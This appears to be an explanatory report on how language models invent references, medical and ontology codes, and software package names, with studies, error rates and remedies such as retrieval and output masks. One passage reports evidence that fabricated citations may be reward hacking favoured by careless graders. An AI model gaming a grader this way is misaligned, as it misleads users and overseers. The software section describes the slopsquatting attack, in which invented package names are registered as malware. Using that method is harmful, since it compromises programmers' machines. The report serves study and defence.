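Peer review removed few of the remaining invented references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. The sample includes only papers that journals accepted, so it doesn't show how many invented references reviewers kept out by rejecting papers.

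A separate audit by Maxim Topaz's group, published in the *Lancet* letter, also covered about 2.5 million papers but counted papers with fabricated references instead of the references themselves. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the rate as one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Both audits found a steep rise, but these rates are far lower than those of Zhao and colleagues. The 2025 rate is about 0.2%, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one unmatched reference had risen by 2 percentage points or more in every collection. The rates probably differ because Topaz's group flagged references one by one and filtered out likely false alarms.

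### What an audit cannot show

Neither audit can show which model produced an invented reference, or whether the author used a chatbot without search, a research assistant that searches the web, or no AI at all. Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in arXiv subfields where a detector found more AI-written text in the abstracts (a correlation of 0.44), but an abstract is weak evidence of how the author compiled the bibliography. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* notes that paper mills, which sell fake papers, and deliberate fraud can also produce invented references.

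The steepest rise in invented references began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search tools may be the reason, but their data can't test this. Searching for titles also can't find real papers cited for claims they don't support, which Zhao and colleagues believe are more common than invented ones.

### How current models do

Researchers have to test models directly to find out which ones invent references. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, a Stanford study published on 2 November, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models. They tested 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend to each result. They count a finding as expired if its trend has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less.

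Invented references are among the 22 findings that have expired. That label alone does not mean that the problem has gone, because a rate of 55% could count as expired once it fell to a fifth of that, or 11%, and the effect can still be strong in individual models. When Queen and Zou sent Walters and Wilder's prompts to recent models, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference, though some other models still did. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets the results for the best current models as at or close to zero.

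Other 2026 tests gave much worse results. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that was not in any of the four databases searched. For the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, partly because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, it invented 21.3% of its references.

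The two studies set tasks of different difficulty and tested different models. A model writing a literature review can choose to cite famous papers. Topaz and colleagues asked for a reference to fit one passage, and 50 of their 69 passages had been published with an invented reference, so some may have no obvious source. The bound on facts seen once suggests that models should do worse on obscure papers. The newest models in the Stanford study also came out after Topaz and colleagues had finished testing.

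The improvement is compatible with the rise in invented references in published papers. The audited papers from 2025 used older models, and many more people may now use AI to find references, so even a low rate of invention can produce a large number of invented references.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that didn't ask for any, and concludes that asking for references causes models to invent them. The finding is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a model that cites nothing can't invent a citation.

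*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) gives stronger evidence by comparing open models before and after post-training on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Asking for citations changed the rate of invention by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base models. Asking for a longer answer did not have the same effect. A scoring program that used only surface features, such as the number of citations, rated the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time. This fits the argument that careless grading rewards guessing. But Naboulsi did not vary the reward during training, and models that have only learned to follow instructions could behave the same way.

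### Real papers, wrong references

Web search nearly eliminates invented papers. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) describes a study by Shin and colleagues in which three models with web search wrote 270 reviews on cardiology topics. The researchers checked all 8,050 references against PubMed, the main index of medical articles. They found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 29.6% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's.

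Only 0.6% of these errors were invented papers, or at most about 14 of the 8,050 references. In 77% of the errors, the reference gave a valid PubMed number that belonged to a different article. Claude Opus 4.8 was also in the test without search, where it invented about a fifth of its references. With search, it invented almost none but still got more than a quarter of its references wrong, though the tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

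A lookup that only checks whether a PubMed number exists would accept all of these mismatched numbers. PubMed assigns numbers to articles roughly in sequence, so most numbers in the range already used belong to some article. A wrong guess is therefore likely to be a valid number, as in the classification that used 900,000 of a million possible codes.

Yesil Science describes the mismatches as real papers cited for claims they do not contain. The study's measure was narrower, because a reference can have the wrong identifier and still name a suitable paper. Topaz and colleagues found similar mismatches in models working without search. One model gave the exact title of a study on fat tissue and the heart, but with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics. Among references with a real title and a working identifier, the journal was right 97.1% of the time, but the author list was right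 only 51.7% of the time. Models typically named the first author correctly and invented the others.

| Error | How to find it |
|---|---|
| The paper does not exist | Search for the title |
| The title is real, but the authors or identifier are wrong | Compare every field with the database record |
| The record is correct, but the paper does not support the claim | Read the paper |

Even the title search needs a database, because language models often misjudge whether a paper exists. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tested models as citation checkers, found that GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of real papers and 75.9% of recent ones. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged only 7.3% of recent papers. Databases are becoming less reliable too, because Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries for papers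 that do not exist.

Comparing whole records catches more errors. Shin and colleagues tested an automated checker on 270 references that experts had reviewed, and it found 60 of the 62 faulty ones. Topaz and colleagues suggest preventing these errors by copying the full record from a database, so that the model has no authors or numbers to fill in. Academic search tools such as Elicit and Consensus already work in a similar way. According to Tay, a librarian who tested 100 references, they almost never invent papers because they retrieve real ones and check the citations with ordinary code. The remaining errors are small mistakes copied from the index and real papers that don't support the claim. Neither Shin's study nor the test of 26 models measured how often cited papers fail to support the claim, so there is much better evidence that errors have shifted from invented papers to mismatched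 records than that they have shifted to unsupportive papers.

A review on PREreview, a site for public comments on preprints, describes a medical writing system whose citation score rose from 40.0 to 90.9 after its developers added a step that checked and repaired references. The replacements had to exist in Crossref or PubMed, but the developers did not report whether they were relevant. A title search would catch an invented reference, but if its replacement has nothing to do with the sentence, somebody can find the error only by reading the paper.

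## Medical codes: why arbitrary identifiers are invented

A model can reproduce the title of a real paper but give the wrong PubMed number. Medical codes cause the same problem on a larger scale because hospitals use them for billing and statistics, where the answer consists only of the code.

Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, tested this by giving four models the official descriptions of more than 27,000 codes and asking for the code that matched each one. The Mount Sinai hospitals in New York had used these codes in a twelve-month period. The codes came from three American systems: ICD-9-CM and ICD-10-CM, an older and a newer classification of diagnoses, and CPT, which covers procedures. GPT-4 did best of the four models.

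| GPT-4's answers | ICD-9-CM | ICD-10-CM | CPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 45.9% | 33.9% | 49.8% |
| Wrong codes that did not exist, as a share of all wrong codes | 2.9% | 18.5% | 6.1% |
| Codes that did not exist, as a share of all answers | 1.6% | 12.2% | 3.1% |

Most of the wrong codes were therefore real, so a lookup would have accepted them. Some were close to the right answer. Mount Sinai's *Despite AI Advancements, Human Oversight Remains Essential* (2024) reports that GPT-4 returned the code for "nodular prostate" when given "nodular prostate without urinary obstruction". Others had no apparent connection to the question. For nearly all the models, the most frequently repeated wrong CPT code was 84120, a test for porphyrins in urine, and Soroush and colleagues could not find out why.

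GPT-4 is now an old model. Later studies have tested newer ones, but on different code systems and mostly on harder tasks. Recent models still invented more than a tenth of their SNOMED CT codes in the tests by Born and colleagues, and GPT-5 on its own coded fewer than half of the German operation reports correctly in the test by Lehmann and colleagues. The problem therefore persisted after GPT-4, but these studies don't measure how much better models have become at looking up a code from its description, and they don't include the strongest models of late 2026.

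### Numbers without meaning

Many medical vocabularies give each term a number unrelated to its meaning. The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) is a list of about 19,000 abnormal features that doctors use to describe patients with rare diseases. In the HPO, seizure is HP:0001250 and ataxia, a loss of coordination, is HP:0001251. A reader couldn't work out either number from the term's name or from the adjacent number.

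How models split numbers into tokens makes this harder. *Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction* (Kim, Park et al., 2026), a study of customs codes, reports that Llama 3 splits 01234567890 into the four tokens "012", "345", "678" and "90". If it splits HPO numbers in the same way, seizure and ataxia share the tokens "000" and "125" and differ only in a final "0" or "1". A model that is unsure of one token can still write something that looks like an identifier. Seven digits allow ten million numbers, and the HPO uses fewer than 19,000, so 99.8% of well-formed HPO numbers are not assigned to any term.

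ICD codes are less arbitrary, because their first three characters give a general category and the later ones add detail. In the test by Soroush and colleagues, GPT-4 was most likely to make errors after the third character. It was also less accurate on longer codes. If a model had a 90% chance of getting each character right, independently of the others, it would get 59% of five-character codes and 48% of seven-character codes right. ICD-9-CM codes have up to five characters and ICD-10-CM codes up to seven. This difference in length may also help to explain why GPT-4 invented more ICD-10-CM codes.

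Some identifiers do carry meaning, such as the gene symbols SOD1 for superoxide dismutase 1 and TP53 for tumor protein p53. *From Memorization to Generalization* (Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) compared these symbols with numbers from the HPO and from the Gene Ontology (GO), whose entries include the parts of a cell.

| What GPT-4o had to supply | Example | Right |
|---|---|---|
| HPO number for a feature | tremor: HP:0001337 | 8.8% |
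| GO number for a part of the cell | nucleus: GO:0005634 | 35.6% |
| Gene symbol for a protein | superoxide dismutase 1: SOD1 | 95.3% |

When given HPO numbers instead of names, GPT-4o could name the feature for only 0.2% of them, possibly because texts usually give the name before the number.

The high score for gene symbols doesn't prove that meaning helps, since they are also far more common in print. Going by the averages in the study's own table, a gene symbol appeared in PubMed Central, a large archive of medical articles, more than a thousand times as often as an HPO number. (The text of the study puts the ratio at about 200.)

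A second experiment gives better evidence. Pericharla and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, by training it further on 200 pairs of terms and identifiers from each vocabulary. Afterwards the model could give the number for 79.5% of the GO terms it had practised. The training didn't help with the GO terms it hadn't practised, where 0.7% of its answers changed from wrong to right and 1.8% from right to wrong.

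Fine-tuning on gene symbols helped somewhat with symbols the model hadn't practised. When it had to name the protein for one of these, 13.9% of its answers became right and 6.0% became wrong, a net gain of about 8 percentage points. Many of these pairs were probably in the model's original training data, so fine-tuning may have made existing knowledge easier to retrieve instead of teaching the model to read the symbols. The same fine-tuning produced no gain for GO numbers.

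An online shop can choose identifiers that carry meaning, such as the Semantic IDs that some recommendation systems use, but a hospital can't renumber an official classification.

### How often a code appears in print

A model has to memorize an identifier that has no meaning, and how well it does so depends on how often the identifier appeared in the training text. *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) tested this on 18,988 HPO terms and 4,023 GO terms for parts of the cell. GPT-4o gave the right identifier for 8.8% of the HPO terms and 17.8% of the GO terms, and Llama 3.1 405B did so for 9.3% and 16.7%. (The higher GO figure in the comparison with gene symbols comes from a smaller set of 1,839 terms.)

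HPO terms are more familiar than GO terms, but their identifiers appear less often in papers. A search of PubMed Central found an average of 30,903 hits per HPO term and 3,962 per GO term, but only 1.1 per HPO identifier and 9.9 per GO identifier. Medical authors often write "seizure" but rarely add HP:0001250, so a model can learn a great deal about seizures and still have almost nothing from which to learn the identifier.

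Some identifiers hardly appear anywhere. Curators have never used 40.4% of HPO terms to describe a disease, and the models gave the right identifier for only 0.3% of those terms, as the bound on facts seen once would suggest.

Hier and colleagues then used nine properties of each term to predict whether a model would get its number right. For HPO terms and GPT-4o, the prediction was correct 95% of the time, but predicting failure for every term would have been correct 91% of the time. How well the prediction ranks terms is a better measure. Given one term that GPT-4o got right and one that it got wrong, the prediction ranked the right one higher in about 95% of cases. The most important properties were how often curators had used the term and how often its number appeared in articles. The term's length and position in the hierarchy mattered little.

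Numbers beginning with three zeros were also easier for the models, but only in the HPO. Hier and colleagues attribute this to the way models split numbers into tokens. Another possible reason is that the zeros leave only four digits to recall, though that should have helped with GO numbers too.

The Mount Sinai results also depend on how often each code is used. The full test counted every code once, however often the hospitals had used it. Soroush and colleagues also drew 200 codes from each system in proportion to their use. On these more common codes, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 45.9 to 78.5% for ICD-9-CM, from 33.9 to 75.5% for ICD-10-CM and from 49.8 to 83.5% for CPT. A hospital that tried such a model on a typical day's work would see much better results than the full test suggests, with errors concentrated in the rare diagnoses. But Mount Sinai cautions that a real coder starts from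 a patient's notes, not the official description, so the test may overstate performance in practice.

Hier and colleagues recommend that authors print the identifier next to the term in their articles. This could help future models with terms that people write about, but not with the many terms that nobody uses.

### Invented names and invented numbers

Two studies of the HPO seem to disagree about how often models invent terms. *Enhancing the Accuracy of Human Phenotype Ontology Identification* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 27 photographs of patients with rare diseases, asking for the most obvious HPO terms and their numbers. Of the 117 terms GPT-4o gave, 67 (57.3%) had the wrong number and 40 (34.2%) were fabricated. *An evaluation of GPT models for phenotype concept recognition* (Groza, Caufield and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on abstracts and clinical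 notes, asking for the HPO numbers of the features they found. Almost all of the numbers they returned existed, and the paper concluded that hallucination was not a concern for this task.

The studies counted different things. Zhong and colleagues called a term fabricated if they could not find it on the HPO website, so their figure is about names. Groza and colleagues counted only numbers that did not exist. They treated a real number given for the wrong feature as an ordinary error, and there were many of these. GPT-4 consistently labelled "Angelman's syndrome", a disease that isn't in the HPO, with the number for *Poor wound healing*. Without a list of candidates in the prompt, only 31 to 47% of the numbers that GPT-4 returned for a document were right, depending on the prompt and the texts. By this measure, it made about as many errors as GPT-4o did with the photographs.

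The tasks also differed. A clinical note usually contains the words for a feature, such as "small umbilical hernia", and the model has to find a number for them. With a photograph, the model has to name the feature before finding its number, and a reasonable description may not be an official term. Zhong and colleagues also held their conversations with GPT-4o in Chinese, which may have made some names harder to match. The two error rates overlap, so they should not be added. For one of the smaller models in the study, 98% of terms had the wrong number and 41% were fabricated.

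GPT-4 rarely wrote a number that did not exist, even though 99.8% of seven-digit numbers match no HPO term, probably because HPO numbers are not spread evenly. According to Hier and colleagues, 34% of them begin with three zeros. That is about 6,500 terms in a block of 10,000 numbers, so a random guess within the block would match a real term about 65% of the time. The examples in Groza and colleagues fit this explanation. All the common wrong numbers they list, such as HP:0001058 for *Poor wound healing*, begin with three zeros, while none of their examples of non-existent numbers do. A model that has learned this pattern will mostly make errors that a lookup can't catch, because the wrong numbers belong to real terms.

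Repeating a prompt may catch some incorrect identifiers. When Groza and colleagues ran the same prompt through GPT-4 five times, about 76% of the correct identifiers appeared in all five runs, but only 28% of the incorrect ones did. Software could therefore flag identifiers that change from run to run, although it would miss the incorrect ones that stay the same.

Invented terms can be useful if somebody checks them. Zhong and colleagues asked 20 junior doctors to describe the photographs with the help of an HPO search site. Ten of them also saw GPT-4o's suggestions, and they described 67.4% of the photographs correctly, against 20.4% for the others. GPT-4o alone described 48% correctly. The doctors could search the site for the suggested words and find the real term. The method failed when GPT-4o overlooked something. It missed the extra fingers or toes in a photograph of a patient with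 Bardet-Biedl syndrome, and only four of the ten doctors who saw its suggestions described that photograph correctly, compared with six of the ten who worked without them.

### Nonsense and misuse in operation codes

Lehmann and colleagues counted non-existent and misused codes separately in their test of GPT-5. Across five set-ups, each with different reference material, GPT-5 produced an average of 18.8 non-existent codes and 15.6 misused ones per 100 operation reports. The non-existent codes were clustered, about three to an affected report, so they appeared in only about 6 of every 100 reports, while misused codes appeared in 13. Looking up each code in the code list would therefore remove more than half of the hallucinated codes, but it would miss the misused ones, which affected more than twice as many reports.

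As reference material, a set of rules for when to use the most common codes worked far better than the official catalogue, with 79 of 100 reports coded correctly and 8 hallucinations. A list of phrases from earlier reports, each with the matching codes, gave 70 correctly coded reports and 2 hallucinations. Combining all three sources gave the best accuracy, but slightly more hallucinations than the phrase list alone. In an earlier study by the same group, surgeons coded 69% of such reports correctly.

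The rules and phrases covered only one type of operation, so every other type would need new ones. A search engine is a more general way to put the relevant part of a vocabulary into the prompt.

### Candidates in the prompt

*Large language models as medical code selectors* tested this approach with ICPC-2, a classification for family doctors with about 1,300 categories. The test used 437 short expressions that people had typed into a Brazilian search engine for these codes. For each one, software searched 73,563 known expressions for those closest in meaning and put 10 to 200 of them, with their codes, into the prompt. The model had to choose one code or return an empty answer if none fitted.

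The study measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of all the correct answers it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search results | 0.43 |
| First search result, with no language model choosing | 0.80 |
| Best language model choosing from the results | 0.87 |

Most of the improvement came from the search. Of the 33 models, 28 did better than the first search result, but the best did so by only 0.07. Most models invented almost no codes, probably because copying a code from the prompt is much easier than remembering it.

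The models seldom used the option of an empty answer, and some chose a code even for an expression that was unintelligible. The researchers divided the wrong answers into three groups:

- In 49%, a right code was among the search results and the model chose another.
- In 35%, the expression was too vague for any code.
- In 16%, a right code existed but the search had not found it.

In the last two groups, which make up just over half of the errors, the model should have returned nothing. A better search engine would help only with the third group, and the researchers estimate it could raise the score by at most about 4 points. Teaching models to abstain might raise it more.

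A poor list of candidate terms can be worse than none. In experiments by Groza and colleagues on clinical notes, GPT-4 reached an F1 of at most 0.47 without candidates. The score rose to 0.75 when the prompt listed the 358 HPO terms known to be in the notes, but nobody would have that list in practice. With 1,165 randomly chosen terms, which happened to include 45% of the ones needed, the score was 0.48. With the terms from a different collection of texts, it fell to 0.24. The model tended to choose from the listed terms even when the right one was missing.

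### Masking diagnosis and customs codes

A mask prevents invented codes entirely, while a prompt only makes them rare. *Explainable ICD Coding via Entity Linking* (Barreiros, Coutinho and colleagues, 2025) used a prefix tree to restrict the output of BioMistral, a medical model with 7 billion parameters, to ICD-10. The tree contained the titles of the codes instead of the codes themselves, so the model wrote ordinary words rather than an arbitrary string. Each title corresponds to one entry in the classification.

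The model received an excerpt from a medical record with the relevant phrase marked, and ten random examples of the task. Every answer was a valid title, but only 6.4% were right on one collection of records and 10.4% on another. Most of the wrong answers were far off. On the first collection, only 31% of the answers were in the right chapter of the classification.

Fine-tuning made a large difference. With the same kind of mask, two fine-tuned versions of the model scored between 57 and 67%. They did worse on rare codes. For codes that appeared at most once in the fine-tuning data, the better version got 47.5% right on the first collection and 36.7% on the second. The experiment included no version without the mask, so it doesn't show how much the mask contributed to any of these results.

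Kim and colleagues did make that comparison, for models without fine-tuning. They used the six-digit codes customs offices assign to goods, of which 5,612 are valid. They tested 11 models, each with at most 14 billion parameters, on 23,355 descriptions of cargo from the port of Busan in South Korea. They applied the mask one digit at a time.

Without fine-tuning, the mask reduced average accuracy from 14.0% to 11.3%. The effect depended on how each model divides numbers into tokens. Accuracy rose from 21.8% to 31.3% for Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit at a time, but fell from 11.3% to 1.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, which usually writes several digits at once.

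Suppose, using made-up probabilities, that the right code is 391000 and Llama gives the token "391" a probability of 0.90, "8" a probability of 0.002 and "3" a probability of 0.001. The mask allows only single digits, so it removes "391" and leaves "8" as the most probable token. The software then writes a valid but wrong code that begins with 8. A tree that stored "391" and "000" as its steps would have avoided this. DeepSeek's model had a different problem. It had learned to write out its reasoning before answering, and the mask prevented it from doing so.

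| Task, with a mask on every answer | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses, first collection | 6.4% | 63.4–66.9% |
| Diagnoses, second collection | 10.4% | 57.1–64.9% |
| Customs codes, average of 11 models | 11.3% | 62.7% |

Fine-tuning with the mask raised the average for customs codes to 62.7% and eliminated the drop for Llama. A further training step, which taught the models how the codes group into chapters and headings, brought the average to 64.0% and the best model to 71.6%. Kim and colleagues say the mask helped the models learn, but they did not fine-tune the same models to write codes without a mask, so the improvement may come mainly from the training. The port had no official codes for the cargo, so the researchers used codes from Gemini 2.5 Flash as the correct answers, which means the scores measure how often a small model agreed with a larger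 one.

The wrong answers often had an obvious cause. One description mentioned "Pirelli brand tyres" but not the type of vehicle. The first four digits, which stand for new tyres, had probabilities of at least 0.99. The fifth, which depends on the vehicle, had a probability of 0.33 and was wrong. The description didn't contain enough information for a full code, but the mask required six digits. Gemini had also guessed the vehicle, from the brand.

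Kim and colleagues therefore tried cutting a code short where the model gave a digit a low probability. If the probability fell below 0.6, they kept only the levels completed before that digit, so the tyres would have stayed at the four-digit heading. This shortened 21.8% of the codes in the test. In 508 cases it removed a wrong ending and kept a correct beginning, but in 360 it removed a correct ending. With a stricter threshold of 0.9, it shortened half of the codes and removed more correct endings than wrong ones. The method also misses errors to which the model assigns a high probability, and it only works for codes whose first digits have a meaning of their own, which those of an HPO number do not.

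## Software packages: when an invented name becomes a security risk

Anyone can turn an invented software package name into a real one, whereas only the body that maintains a medical classification can do the same with an invented diagnosis code. A package is a ready-made piece of code that other programs can use. Programmers publish packages in public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, and others install them with a single command. For example, `pip install requests` fetches the package named `requests` from PyPI. Neither registry reviews a new package before it goes online.

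Attackers can exploit the package names that models invent. In the attack Churilov describes, someone asks a model many programming questions, collects the invented names and publishes malicious packages under them. Before a package is published under an invented name, the install command fails and does no harm. Afterwards, when a programmer asks a similar question, the model may recommend the name again. If the programmer installs the package, the attacker's code runs on the programmer's computer. The attacker doesn't need to contact the programmer or tamper with the model. Publishing is free, and Churilov estimates that putting some 40,000 questions to five models cost about $1,160 in model fees.

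Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word "slopsquatting" for this attack in April 2025, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026). The word combines "AI slop" with "typosquatting", the older trick of registering a misspelling of a popular package's name and waiting for someone to type it. A programmer may notice an odd package name before installing it, but a coding agent, a system in which a model runs commands itself, can install the package before anyone has read the name.

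### How often models invent packages

Joseph Spracklen led the first large study of the problem, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. Sixteen models from 2023 and 2024 wrote 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download and run. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. Altogether, the models invented 205,474 different package names.

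Churilov repeated the study in April 2026 with the same questions, half about Python and half about JavaScript. About half of the questions came from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask each other for help, and a language model had written the rest. He collected every package name from the install commands and import statements in 199,840 answers. The November 2026 version of his paper gives these rates:

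| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Share of answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini comes last in one column and first in the other because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions, and an answer without code can't contain an invented package.

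The open model, DeepSeek V3.2, now does about as well as the commercial ones, but small open models are still much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) tested eight small open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and found an average hallucination rate of 29.7% across four programming languages. Churilov did not test the stronger models released since April, or agents that can look up a name before using it. The test questions have also been public since January 2025, so some of the five models may have seen them in training.

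All five models invented 104 of the same names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These are the most useful names for an attacker, since a single registration could reach users of all five. Just over half differ by one character from the name of a real package. Churilov suspects that the models learned some of the others from tutorials that call a package by an informal name. Four of the JavaScript names begin with `@ember/`, a prefix that belongs to one organisation, so outsiders can't register them.

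### Correct code that looked like an error

A Python package's import name can differ from its name on PyPI. For example, programmers install `opencv-python` but write `import cv2`. Software that looks up `cv2` on PyPI therefore counts a correct import as an invented package.

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper made this mistake. They also used package lists from 2025, which lacked packages published between then and the test. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the corrections reduced the number of mentions counted as invented from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 removed, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 were packages that already existed when the model named them, and 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name. The rates of all five models fell by about a fifth, from 4.62–6.10% to 3.63–5.02%.

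Djire and colleagues found that other studies had made a related mistake by counting modules such as `os` and `math` as inventions. These modules come with Python, so they don't need an entry on PyPI. In tests by Djire and colleagues, this mistake raised the measured rate of invented names for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov checked for such modules but found none among his candidates.

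These corrections make the 2026 figures harder to compare with those from 2024. Churilov reused the original study's method of extracting names, including its known false alarms, but only the 2026 figures have been corrected. Without the corrections, the 2026 models score about the same as the commercial models of 2024, so there is little evidence that commercial models improved on these questions over the two years.

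Models may invent package names much less often on everyday tasks. Hillah and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 189 tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems that rely on well-known libraries. The only names that seemed invented were `cv2` and `dateutil`, and both are correct import names. At the rate Churilov found for Python, about 10 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 189 programs would have contained an invented package. The choice of tasks probably explains most of the difference, since a model seldom has to guess when a task calls for a famous library. Churilov also counted install commands. His table of import names covers only about 1,157 common ones, so some of the names he still counted as invented may be correct imports.

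Hillah and colleagues then wrote 100 prompts that asked for obscure or made-up libraries, such as "a library called pyzenith". This time, 244 of the 600 programs imported something that did not exist.

### Who registers the names

Churilov's models invented 2,282 different names. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of them, or 1.1%. At least one of the new packages contained malware, which npm removed. Two others were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the code of the remaining 22. Researchers may have registered some of the names to keep them away from attackers.

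An accident tested whether publishing such names attracts attackers. On 30 April 2026, a day after sending PyPI's security team the list of names shared by all five models, Churilov mistakenly uploaded it to a public website, where it stayed until November. People registered 1 of the 104 names on the corrected list and 24 of the 2,178 other names, about 1% of each group. The test was too small to rule out a moderate effect, since it could reliably have detected only a rise from 1% to about 10%.

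The models also recommended at least 23 names that had belonged to malicious packages, which the registries had removed before the test.

### Remedies that lower the rate

Djire and colleagues tested two remedies that leave the model unchanged. With retrieval, software searches the registry for packages that suit the task and adds five of them to the prompt. This lowered the average hallucination rate of the eight small models from 29.7% to 18.1%. It helped with Python, Ruby and Rust but made seven of the eight models worse at JavaScript, where the rate rose by 12.7 percentage points on average. The researchers suspect a fault in the npm index or in the search settings. GPT-4 similarly did worse at labelling clinical notes when its prompt contained an unsuitable list of terms.

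In self-checking, the model reviews its own answer and may revise it up to five times. This reduced the average rate only to 25.6%. Choosing the most probable token at every step, instead of drawing at random, worked equally well and took no extra time.

Asking a larger model from the same family may not help much either. In *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026), a program passed a case to Llama 3.3 70B when Llama 3.1 8B could not get the answer right. The larger model produced acceptable code in only 14 of 85 cases, and the two models often invented the same names.

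Retrieval and self-checking are more useful when the question contains a false name. Djire and colleagues told models to install packages that did not exist, and 77.2% of the Python packages in Gemma 3 4B's answers were invented. Self-checking reduced this to 37.7% and retrieval to 11.4%.

Other remedies change the model. The 2025 study fine-tuned two models on answers without invented packages. This removed most inventions from one of them, but both became much worse at programming. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, developed a more selective method, which they call adaptive unlearning. It repeats four steps:

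1. The model answers a programming question several times.
2. Software looks up every package name in the answers.
3. Training raises the probability of the real names, lowers that of the invented ones and keeps the rest of the text close to what it was.
4. Once a question no longer produces inventions, the model rewords it and the process starts again.

The table compares fine-tuning and unlearning. The coding score for fine-tuning is the share of tasks solved on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. For unlearning, it is the average score on four such tests.

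| Method and model | Invented packages | Coding score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 16.14% → 2.66% | 72.6% → 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning, CodeLlama 7B | 26.28% → 10.27% | 18.3% → 4.3% |
| Unlearning, DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 21.23% → 2.56% | 67.0% → 68.6% |
| Unlearning, DeepSeek-Coder 16B | 27.75% → 6.13% | 77.4% → 73.2% |

Unlearning did far less damage, but its test was narrow. Spracklen and colleagues trained the models on 20 questions chosen because they provoked many invented package names, then tested them on 40 rewordings of the same questions. The results show that the effect holds when the questions are reworded, but not how well it carries over to unrelated programming tasks.

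A falling hallucination rate can also mean that a model recommends fewer packages. In *PackMonitor*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined retrieval with self-checking for CodeLlama. The share of recommended packages that were invented fell from 6.27% to 1.30%, but the total number the model recommended also fell, from 1,004 to 231.

### A mask that switches on after "pip install"

None of these methods brings the rate to zero. A mask can, because a registry is a finite list. But a mask that allowed only package names would prevent the model from writing anything else, including the program itself. Liu and colleagues' system, PackMonitor, therefore uses the mask for only a few words at a time.

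A parser, software that works out the structure of a text, reads the answer as the model writes it and distinguishes install commands in code blocks from other code and ordinary prose. When `pip install` appears as a command in a code block, the parser switches the mask on. One command can list several packages, so the mask starts afresh after each name and stays on until the line ends.

The mask gets its rules from a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads a string symbol by symbol and accepts or rejects it. The prefix tree for the three library headings was a simple automaton. Liu and colleagues built theirs from all 706,618 names on PyPI at the time of their experiments. It reads single characters, but the model's tokens may contain several, so the software checks each token by feeding its characters to the automaton one by one. If the automaton reaches a point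 where no name on the list can continue, the mask forbids the token. Many tokens begin with the same characters, so the software stores the tokens in their own prefix tree and checks each shared beginning only once.

As with the headings, the mask lets a space or a new line end a name only when the name is complete.

Liu and colleagues use Protocol Buffers, a Google format for exchanging data between programs, as an example. Python code imports it as `google.protobuf`, and a model may therefore recommend installing `google-protobuf`. PyPI had no package of that name. The correct one is `protobuf`. Suppose the whole registry consisted of `protobuf`, `google-auth` and `google-auth-oauthlib`:

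| Written so far | Next character allowed | May the name end here? |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | p or g | No |
| `google` | - | No |
| `google-` | a | No |
| `google-auth` | - | Yes |
| `google-auth-oauthlib` | none | Yes |

Suppose the model has written `google` and its most probable next token is `-protobuf`. The automaton accepts the hyphen but has no path for the "p" that follows, so the mask forbids the token and the model cannot write `google-protobuf`.

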